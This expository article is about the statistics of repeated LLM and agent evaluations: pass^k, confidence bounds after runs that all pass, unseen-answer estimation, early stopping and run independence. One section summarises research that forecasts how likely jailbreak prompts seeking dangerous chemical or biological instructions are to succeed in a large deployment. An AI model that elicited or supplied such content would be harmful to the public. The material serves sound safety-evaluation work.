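An agent that always fails gets full marks on the outcome score, so measuring repeated success requires a different measure. τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

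For a task with success probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. To estimate it from n runs with c successes, an evaluator calculates

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. The evaluator then averages this over the tasks. Like the share of matching pairs, the estimate is unbiased.

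When runs are classed only as successes or failures, D = 2p(1 − p) = 2(p − p²), which is twice the difference between pass^1 and pass^2. This also holds when all three are averaged over tasks.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use pass^k to test customer-service agents with simulated users of different personalities. They give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to choose 8 of those 10 trials contains all 8 successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They interpret this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience.

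If each run had an 80% chance of success, eight in a row would succeed with probability 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The estimator gives a much lower figure because it draws from the ten recorded runs without replacement. The chance of drawing a success starts at 8/10, then falls to 7/9, 6/8, and so on down to 1/3 for the eighth run. Successes in future runs wouldn't reduce the chance of success in later ones, so it would stay at 0.8.

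The estimator is still right on average. The table shows what it gives for an agent with a true success rate of 0.8.

| Successes in 10 runs | Probability | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding the results gives 16.8%, the true value, but no single experiment can produce that number. When k is close to n, the estimate for one task is nearly useless and becomes informative only when averaged with estimates for many other tasks.

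Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power isn't a good general solution. For the same agent, it would give 28.7% on average, because the experiments with nine or ten successes raise the average more than the others lower it. After 8 successes in 10 runs, 16.8% is a more sensible guess than 2.2%, but the true success rate could easily be much higher or lower than 0.8.

In a separate experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran a support agent 16 times for each combination of task and user personality. When users asked whether they could get a refund, pass^1 was between 0.88 and 0.94, but pass^8 was between 0.23 and 0.50. The lower figure in each range corresponds to 14 successes out of 16, and the higher figure to 15. One extra failure roughly halved pass^8, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.50 is weak evidence of which personality the agent handles better.

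### Why tasks of unequal difficulty raise pass^k

Another problem with the forecast for eight users is that pass^8 measures eight runs of the same task, while eight users will usually bring different tasks.

If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is 50%. Its pass^8 is also 50%, because all eight runs succeed on half of the tasks. But if eight users each bring a task chosen at random, the probability that the agent succeeds for all of them is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would also have a pass^8 of about 0.4%.

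The average of pᵏ over the tasks is at least as large as the kth power of the average p. The two are equal only when k = 1 or every task has the same p. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because pᵏ curves upwards, so a task with p above the average raises the result by more than a task equally far below the average lowers it. For example, two tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average success rate of 0.5, which gives 0.25 when squared, but the average of their squared success rates is 0.41.

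The effect is large on real benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. Each model was tested with two scaffolds (the software that gives the model its tools) and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times per task, for 60,000 runs in total. The table gives results for two combinations at the models' recommended temperatures. The last column gives the chance that five runs either all succeed or all fail.

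| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@1 to the fifth power | pass^5 | pass@5 | All five runs have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 52.9% | 62.6% |

Devstral-2's pass^5 is 49.1%. It would be 10.3% if the model had the same chance of solving every task, so there must be many tasks it nearly always solves. Outcomes can also be consistent when pass^5 is low. DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks in all five runs and failed 47.1% in all five.

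The study's introduction gives 24.9 percentage points as the largest gap between best and worst performance. According to the detailed results, this figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in the table.

Overall accuracy hides most of this variation, as it did in the multiple-choice tests of small models. Devstral-2 scored between 61.8% and 65.0% over the ten repetitions in the table's configuration, although five runs would give mixed outcomes on 27% of tasks. Across all 12 combinations, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs a benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

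### How early two runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also recorded the first token at which two runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

In one example at temperature zero, the smaller model Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The wording may not have caused the failure, but once the texts differed, the runs issued different commands and got different results.

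Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the benchmark scores more stable, and it sometimes lowered them. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

### Agents that operate a computer

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that click and type on a simulated desktop. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% all ten times, so its outcome varied between runs on about 42% of tasks.

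In most of their experiments, the researchers ran each task three times. They also rewrote the instructions to state the criteria for success explicitly, using information from the program that grades the runs.

| Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | Range for D | pass^3 with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.454 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.09–0.18 | 0.673 |
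| Kimi 2.5 | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.382 |

The range for D follows from the original pass^1 and pass^3. A task with two successes in three runs adds the same amount to D as to the gap between pass^1 and pass^3, and a task with one success adds twice as much to D as to the gap. The estimate of D must therefore be between one and two times the gap.

Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three models. Some of the original failures probably came from reasonable interpretations that the grading program rejected, much as programs can reasonably differ in how they handle an empty list. The clearer instructions also made the tasks easier, since pass^1 rose too.

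Making the model deterministic helped less consistently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller models at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference, which removes the effect of server load on the model's arithmetic. This raised pass^3 from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.166 for Qwen. Pass^3 was still lower than pass^1 for all three, so some tasks succeeded on one run and failed on another. The remaining differences presumably came from the simulated computer, such as how quickly a window loaded.

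The researchers also tested the same three models with both deterministic inference and a fixed high-level plan. pass^3 was then 0.188 for OpenCUA, 0.169 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 0.219 for Qwen. Compared with deterministic inference alone, the plan raised the score for Qwen and lowered it for UI-TARS-1.5. A fixed plan may make an agent easier to audit, but it doesn't reliably make the outcome more repeatable, and a bad plan can make the agent fail every time.

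## Ten passes out of ten: what a few runs can show

Many agents that fail fairly often would still look reliable over ten runs, because they can succeed in all ten. The same is true of generated software. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) proposes that developers maintain a written specification instead of source code and have a model write the program again whenever they need it. To test the idea, Di Santi wrote two specifications and kept them fixed. One describes a program that prices orders, with discounts, tax and rounding, and the other a program that decides who may read, change or approve which company records.

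GPT-5.6 Luna, running at a temperature above zero, wrote ten programs from each specification without seeing any earlier program. All ten pricing programs passed all 1,013 checks, and all ten authorization programs passed all 1,020. Di Santi reports a "stability" of 1.00 for each set, but acknowledges that ten runs without a failure only loosely limit the failure rate.

### The highest failure rate compatible with ten passes

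Suppose each run fails with probability θ and the runs are independent (an assumption discussed in the next section). Then all ten runs pass with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰.

| Failure rate θ | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten passes | 90% | 60% | 35% | 11% | 5% |

A model that writes a faulty program one time in ten would get a perfect score in about a third of such experiments. To find the upper confidence bound, we look for the failure rate at which ten passes would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives

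θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

So the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that an evaluator who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of experiments, whatever the true failure rate is. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 26%.

The bound on non-replicability (D) is looser still. If ten outputs all fall in one answer group, that group's probability may be as low as 0.74. Two runs would then both land in it 55% of the time, and if the remaining outputs all differ, D is 0.45. Five separate matching pairs of programs, which also take ten runs, give the same bound.

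More checks on the same ten programs don't improve the bound, just as more inputs didn't help when comparing ten programs with each other. Treating the 10,130 pricing checks as independent runs would wrongly give a bound of 0.03%. The checks test whether each program is right, and a program that passes 1,000 random cases could still be wrong on up to 0.3% of such cases.

Pooling the two experiments helps a little. Twenty passes out of twenty put an upper bound of 14% on the average of the two failure rates. Either specification's rate could still be higher. Di Santi reports the two separately because their requirements and checks differ.

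### Other ways to calculate the bound

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. For ten runs, the rule gives 30%, which is somewhat too high.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before any runs. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that the rate exceeds θ is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹, so the bound is the same as if there had been one more passing run. For ten passes it is 24%. Unlike the 26% bound, this one means that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower, provided that the prior was reasonable.

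Most textbooks and many papers use the normal approximation to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed success rate p̂, and the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. When every run passes, p̂ is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

| Runs, all passing | Exact bound | Rule of three | Uniform prior | Normal approximation |
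|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 53% | 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 24% | 0 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.2% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0 |

If the true failure rate is 5%, all ten runs pass in 60% of experiments. In those experiments, the supposed 95% interval contains only zero, so it misses the true value.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals fail. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

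The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average varies, also fell short. When all ten runs pass, every resample also contains ten passes, so the bootstrap estimates no variation.

The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval both came close to the stated confidence at every sample size. The Wilson interval is an older formula that keeps a sensible width when all the results are the same. The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main test because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. In other tests, where models mostly do well or mostly do badly, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

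Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious for general use, since its intervals are wider than necessary. But after ten passes out of ten, the choice of method hardly matters. The uniform-prior bound of 24% is too low in at most 6.6% of experiments instead of 5%. It matters more that standard software returns two-sided intervals. For ten passes, the two-sided Bayesian interval puts the failure rate between 0.2% and 28%, which rules out a model that never fails, while a one-sided upper bound still allows for one.

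### 299 clean runs for a bound of 1%

Valentin and colleagues use the formula ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) when comparing pairs of programs. The same formula gives the number of runs that must all pass to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most ε.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed, all passing | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

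One failure in ten runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 39%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 473 runs if one of them fails, instead of 299 if none do.

Even a good model can fail the test of 299 clean runs. If it fails on average once in 1,000 runs, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. An evaluator who wants to pass such models more often has to plan for more runs and allow a few failures.

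Benchmarks often spread their runs over many questions instead, which gives a tight bound on the average but not on any one question. In Suzuki's study of medical device documents, gemini-3.8-flash gave the same label in all five runs on each of 70 prompts. Two separate pairs of runs per prompt give 140 comparisons with no mismatch, so D averaged over these prompts is at most about 2%. But for any single prompt, the chance that the next label is different could still be as high as 45% after five matching labels.

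For a claim about new prompts, the number of prompts matters more than the number of runs. If the 70 prompts were a random sample, five runs would disagree on at most 4.2% of similar prompts. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, and found that intervals were too narrow when they treated every answer as independent. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Repeated answers to one question also form a group.

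### When none of ten runs reproduces an answer

Suppose a user reports that a model gave a dangerous answer. An engineer runs the same prompt ten times, never sees the answer, and closes the report as not reproducible. By the same calculation as before, with "the answer appears" in place of "the run fails", ten runs without the answer are compatible with up to a 26% chance that it appears on the next run. The engineer would need 299 runs without it to lower that bound to 1%.

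The same caution applies to claims that a model can't do something. In *HoarePrompt*, Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave four models a short program with one wrongly indented line. The program was supposed to find the largest product of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list, but the indentation made it update its best result only once, after the loop had ended. The researchers note that it is hard to show that a model fails at a task, because its answers vary and depend on the prompt, so they wrote six prompts and collected ten responses to each. Qwen2.5-7B found the bug in none of its 60 responses.

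Averaged over the six prompts, the model's chance of finding the bug is at most 4.9%. For any single prompt, the bound is 26%, because only ten responses used that wording. One of the six could be a fairly good prompt, since a prompt that finds the bug 26% of the time would still miss it in all ten responses about 5% of the time.

In a stricter kind of non-match, all ten answers differ from each other, so the estimate of D is 1. One answer could still be much more common than the rest, because an answer with a probability of 39% has a 5% chance of appearing at most once in ten runs. If all the other answers were rare, D would be about 0.84.

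### Missing a minority answer

A small number of runs can also miss answers that are uncommon but not rare. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in five runs and a 35% chance of not appearing in ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This matters when the less common answer is harmful. If one run in ten produces the answer that undercooked poultry is safe, most evaluators who run the question five times will miss it and report that the model is consistent and correct.

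### Ten out of ten against six out of ten

Suppose one model passes ten runs out of ten and another passes six out of ten. The difference looks large. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split this uneven would arise if the two models were equally good. There are 20 runs and four failures. If the failures could equally well have fallen on any of the 20 runs, all four would land on the second model with probability

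C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 = 0.043

If the two models were equally reliable, all four failures would be as likely to fall on the first model as on the second, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten runs each, the second model would have to fail five times for the difference to be significant (p = 0.033).

Bowyer and colleagues found that Fisher's test is too cautious with small samples, and recommend a Bayesian comparison with uniform priors. For ten passes against six, out of ten runs each, this gives a 98.2% probability that the first model has the higher success rate, and the 95% interval for the difference just excludes zero. The difference therefore meets the conventional threshold under the Bayesian comparison but not under Fisher's test. These twenty runs make it likely that the first model is better,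 but they are too few to establish it by a strict standard or to show by how much.

Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. An evaluator using Fisher's test needs roughly 85 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 95% success rate from an 80% one. Sixty responses can still be enough to reveal a modest effect. When Bouras and colleagues repeated their test with notes added to the program, describing in plain language what was true at each point, Qwen2.5-7B found the bug in 7 of 60 responses. Comparing this with the earlier 0 of 60 gives a p-value of 0.013, if we ignore the differences between the six prompts.

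### Answers that have not appeared yet

When a question has many possible answers, a small sample will probably miss some of them. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area. In butterfly records that the naturalist Corbet collected in the early 1940s, 118 species appeared exactly once, which suggests that many others were never recorded.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses these single appearances. If f₁ answers have appeared exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next run gives a new answer is about

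f₁ / n

If ten runs give answer A six times, B twice, and C and D once each, then f₁ is 2 and the estimated chance of a new answer is 20%. This is the result of setting aside each run in turn and checking whether its answer appears among the other nine. The answer is missing only for the runs that gave C and D, so two of the ten answers would have been new.

The estimate fails when all ten answers match, as in the case this section began with. No answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero. The normal approximation gives the same false certainty, and the 26% bound is the better guide.

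McCabe and colleagues use the estimate to work out how many meanings a model could produce. If the four observed meanings account for 80% of the total probability, the estimated total is 4 / 0.8 = 5 meanings. This assumes that the meanings are about equally likely, but the missing 20% could also be spread over a hundred rare ones.

### Why entropy from few runs is too low

Unseen answers lower the estimate of semantic entropy. When an evaluator calculates it by counting answers, n runs can produce at most n groups, so the estimate can't exceed ln n. Ten runs can't give an estimate above 2.30 nats, even if the model has 100 equally likely answers and a true entropy of 4.61 nats.

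The estimate is also too low on average when it is far from the limit. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the true entropy is 0.325, but the average estimate from ten runs is 0.267. About a third of the time, the second answer never appears in the ten runs, so the estimate is zero.

No formula can remove this error completely, because the average of any score calculated from n runs is a polynomial in the answer probabilities (a sum of terms such as p₁²p₂), and p ln p is not a polynomial. D contains only squares of these probabilities, so it is a polynomial. The share of disagreeing pairs therefore estimates D correctly on average from as few as two runs, even if most possible answers have never appeared.

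Researchers who need entropy can still reduce the error with a method from ecology that Chao and Shen published in 2003. It first multiplies each answer's observed share by the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of the observed answers. It then divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by the chance that n runs would include that answer. This gives more weight to the rare answers that appeared, to account for similarly rare ones that did not. In the example with counts of six, two, one and one, the method raises the entropy estimate from 1.09 to 1.42.

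McCabe and colleagues changed the first adjustment. The Good–Turing formula fails when every answer is different, because it then estimates the coverage as zero. They therefore calculate a second estimate of the number of meanings from how strongly the answers entail one another. They use the larger of the two estimates, or only the second if all the answers differ.

They tested this on five models and four sets of questions. They compared estimates from ten runs with a reference value, the entropy from 100 runs weighted by the model's own probabilities. The new method had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations, and the improvement was largest where answers varied most. For Phi-3.5 on questions with many correct answers, the average squared error fell from 1.91 to 0.73 squared nats. That still corresponds to an error of about 0.85 nats, more than the entropy of a coin toss.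 The reference value may also be too low, since even 100 runs can miss answers.

Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, take a more general approach that uses only how many answers appeared once, twice and so on, ignoring which answers they were. They find the set of answer probabilities that best fits those numbers and calculate entropy from it. In tests with four language models on three datasets, this estimate detected wrong answers better than entropy calculated directly from the answer counts in 9 of 12 combinations, but never by more than 0.015 in AUROC. They attribute the modest gain to the small number of answers per question. Such a correction can make better use of ten runs, but it can't recover much about answers that never appeared in them.

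### How researchers choose the number of runs

Few researchers choose the number of runs by calculating what it would let them detect. McCabe and colleagues used ten because more runs would cost more and earlier studies had used ten. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used two to five, depending on the provider's rate limits, and three per prompt in a later experiment.

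In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether models change their answers when an irrelevant sentence comes before the question. They ran each question 30 times with such sentences and 30 times without. In a preliminary study, the models' measured performance settled after about 20 runs, so they chose 30 to be cautious.

Thirty runs are better than three, but a flat curve is weak evidence that 30 are enough. Each new run can change a running average less than the one before, and the 21st can move it by at most about 5 percentage points. Averaging over many questions flattens the curve further. Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions correctly half the time. Between 20 and 30 runs, its overall accuracy will typically move by less than half a percentage point. But after 30 runs, the estimated accuracy on any one question has a standard error of 9 percentage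 points.

The table shows what different numbers of runs provide for a single question.

| Runs | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing an answer with probability 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| Standard error of a 50% success rate, in points | 29 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Highest entropy that counting can show, in nats | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.40 |

The right number of runs therefore depends on the purpose. Five runs per question may be plenty for estimating an average over hundreds of questions, but far too few to certify one prompt that a company will use every day.

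### A test that can't fail

Sarkar tried to find out how many runs are enough, but discovered that the test would always find some number to be enough. Sarkar asked models to break a prompt into its parts, such as rules and conditions, and counted the parts in each run. The number of runs needed was defined as the smallest r for which the average count over the first r runs, and every later running average, stayed close to the average over all the runs.

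Suppose three runs find 6, 10 and 14 parts. The running averages are 6, 8 and 10, and they show no sign of settling. But the average over all three runs is also 10, so the count passes the test as having stabilised at the third run. The last running average always equals the overall average, because both are the average of the same numbers. Of 98 combinations of model and prompt, 48 passed the test only because of this.

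A second problem was that the documentation described the permitted difference as 5% of the average, but the program used 0.05 parts. With counts that averaged between 5 and 18, this made the program's test much stricter than the documented one. Of the 98 combinations, 50 settled before their last run under the program's test and 80 under the documented one. Sarkar found nothing in the data to favour either test and concluded that the study can't support any fixed number of runs.

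At a minimum, an evaluator should record a combination that passes only at the last run as "not settled yet". This is only a partial fix because the average after the second-to-last run shares most of its data with the overall average. Comparing the first half of the runs with the second half would be a fairer test, because the two halves have no runs in common.

Sarkar also checked how firmly the data supported a ranking of eight models by consistency. When the prompts were resampled 10,000 times, the least consistent model stayed in last place 99% of the time, but the top model stayed first only 68% of the time. The top model's score came from only three prompts. By the time of this check, about ten weeks after the measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, including the top two. Nobody could run those models again to settle the ranking, so an evaluator of hosted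 models may have only one chance to collect enough runs.

### Stopping early

The bounds above hold only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand, as Di Santi did, rather than continuing until the results looked good. A model that fails one run in five takes about 42 runs on average to pass ten in a row. An evaluator who reported only those ten passes would claim an upper bound of 26%. With enough runs, an evaluator could claim the same bound for a model that fails half the time.

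Developers sometimes discard runs unintentionally. A developer who adjusts the prompt after each failure and starts counting again has a good reason to restart, since the new prompt may be better. But each restart is another chance to get ten passes by luck. If the true failure rate stays at 26%, three attempts at ten runs give a 14% chance of at least one perfect ten. A fresh set of runs on the final prompt, with the number fixed beforehand, solves this.

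Repeatedly checking a comparison causes a similar problem. If an evaluator tests two equally good models for a difference at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

Stopping at the first failure is safe if the plan was to require 299 clean runs. One failure means that the model has not met the requirement, so the remaining runs can't change the result. Bad models can therefore be rejected after few runs. A model that fails 5% of the time will be rejected after about 20 runs on average. The evaluator shouldn't use those runs to estimate the failure rate, though. For a model that fails 10% of the time, dividing one failure by the number of runs gives an average estimate of about 26%, because an early failure produces a very high estimate.

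### Forecasting rare behaviour in a large deployment

A bound of 1% may be good enough for a person who runs a prompt a few times, but it allows up to 10,000 failures for a company that handles a million requests. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They start from the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the chance that a single run on that prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe after ten runs. But if a deployment receives many such prompts, some of them will produce the behaviour. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

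1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 prompts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, this comes to 63%.

Most of the risk often comes from a few bad prompts, so the researchers forecast how bad the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of several hundred test prompts.
2. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
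3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. Because the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 1% and the worst in 1,000 has 10%. Then −ln p has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. If it keeps halving, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 32%, and the worst in 100,000 will have 56%.

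The main tests used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that try to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the real one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000. Their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

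The average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, because the main tests measured the chance of one exact sentence. The average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller test that counted any response containing a key piece of information, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

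The forecasts depend on fitting a line, and ten clean runs on one prompt would provide nothing to fit it to. For an exact sentence, the researchers could calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities. For the broader test, they had to run each prompt 100 times, or 500 times for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced anything.

The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where this is false, and they note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Each forecast relies on only ten scores, so a different sample of test prompts can change it considerably. The largest deployments in the study were three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. The researchers think the line could extend to billions of requests, but extending it that far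 from 1,000 test prompts would span at least six orders of magnitude.

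## Whether repeated runs are independent

The bound of 26% after ten passes assumes that the runs are identically distributed and independent. Runs are identically distributed if each has the same probability of giving each answer. They are independent if the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for another.

Runs can fail to be independent or fail to be identically distributed without failing at both. Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt in January and again in July, and the provider replaces the model in between. The two runs are independent but not identically distributed. If a service instead stores its first reply and returns it nine more times, the ten replies are identically distributed but not independent, and they provide only as much information as one run.

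### One physics question asked for three months

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, tested whether a model's average score depends on when someone asks. (Another version of the study is titled *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*.) They used one snapshot of GPT-4o at temperature 1 and one question from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can power two bulbs. The model earned 0.25 points for each of the four options that it correctly selected or left out.

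They sent the question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. A technical fault cost them about a day of data, which left 6,930 answers with an average score of 0.632. The scores showed no significant upward or downward trend. To look for cycles, the researchers took these steps:

1. Average the ten scores at each time point.
2. Use Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies, to measure how strong each wave is.
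3. Shuffle the time points 1,000 times, which destroys any cycles, and repeat the analysis on each shuffled series.
4. Call a wave significant if it is stronger than 95% of the waves at the same frequency in the shuffled data.

Six waves passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None had a period of 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff explain by a daily cycle whose strength changes over the week. Such a cycle would produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. They calculate that the six waves explain 20.3% of the variance in the ten-run averages. Added together, the waves make the score swing by up to 0.139.

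The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. If there were no cycles, each of the roughly 87 frequencies analyzed would still have a 5% chance of passing. About four would then pass by luck, and six or more would pass roughly a quarter of the time.

The spread of the scores also suggests that any daily and weekly cycles were much smaller than the study reports. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent scores should have one of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The actual figure was 0.083, so changes over time seem to explain only about 2% of the variance in the averages. If cycles explained 20%, the standard deviation should have been about 0.090, and with almost 700 averages, it would be unusual to get a figure as low as 0.083 by chance.

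### Ten runs within one minute

Ten runs made within one minute estimate how the model behaves in that minute. Suppose a model always answers A from Monday to Friday and B at weekends. Ten runs in one minute will all agree, so the estimate of non-replicability (D) will be zero. But two runs at separate random times will disagree 41% of the time.

In general, if a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with a probability p that changes over time,

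D at separate times = average D within a session + 2 × variance of p

where a session is a set of runs made close together. Runs from one session can therefore look more consistent than runs spread over weeks, and on average they never look less consistent. The difference is small unless p changes a lot. If p alternates between 0.85 and 0.95, D is 0.175 within a session and 0.18 across sessions.

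Even with cycles as large as Tschisgale and Wulff report, ten runs in one minute would be nearly as informative about the physics question as ten spread over weeks. The standard error of the average score would be 0.090 instead of 0.082. The difference is greater for larger batches. A thousand runs in one minute would have a standard error of 0.038 instead of 0.008, because adding runs within the same minute doesn't reduce the error from variation between minutes.

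### Changes over several weeks

*Jagged competencies* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral on research tasks over fifteen weeks, using the same prompts and documents. The three models differed significantly in consistency, but models could behave deterministically when the task had specific, well-defined constraints. Consistency over weeks therefore depends partly on the task, so the physics result may not carry over to other tasks.

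Tschisgale and Wulff cite another study in which hosted models' performance on radiology questions changed between tests a month apart. They also cite one in which GPT-4o's scores on selected physics problems differed significantly after six weeks.

A difference between answers collected on two dates can come from a change in the model or from ordinary variation between runs. An evaluator needs several runs on each date to distinguish these causes.

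### What can break the assumptions

The table separates effects that researchers or providers have documented from ones that are only plausible.

| Cause | Assumption at risk | Documented | Only plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server load | Identical distribution | Load has daily and weekly cycles, and batch size can change the text | Answers get worse at busy times |
| Updates behind an unchanged name | Identical distribution | Performance can shift within a day | Providers make many more changes that nobody notices |
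| Caching | Both | Reusing stored computation can change answers | A service returns an old reply without running the model |
| Shared memory, servers or tools | Independence | Earlier answers in the prompt can make later ones more similar | One agent's leftover files affect the next run |
| Seeds | Independence | The same seed can reproduce a reply exactly | A service reuses a seed without telling users |

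**Server load.** *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to the hosted models it studied were lowest around 6 to 8 a.m. and highest around 3 to 4 p.m. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) also found a weekly pattern. Users can notice the effect on speed. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times varied up to 69-fold for the same question and output length.

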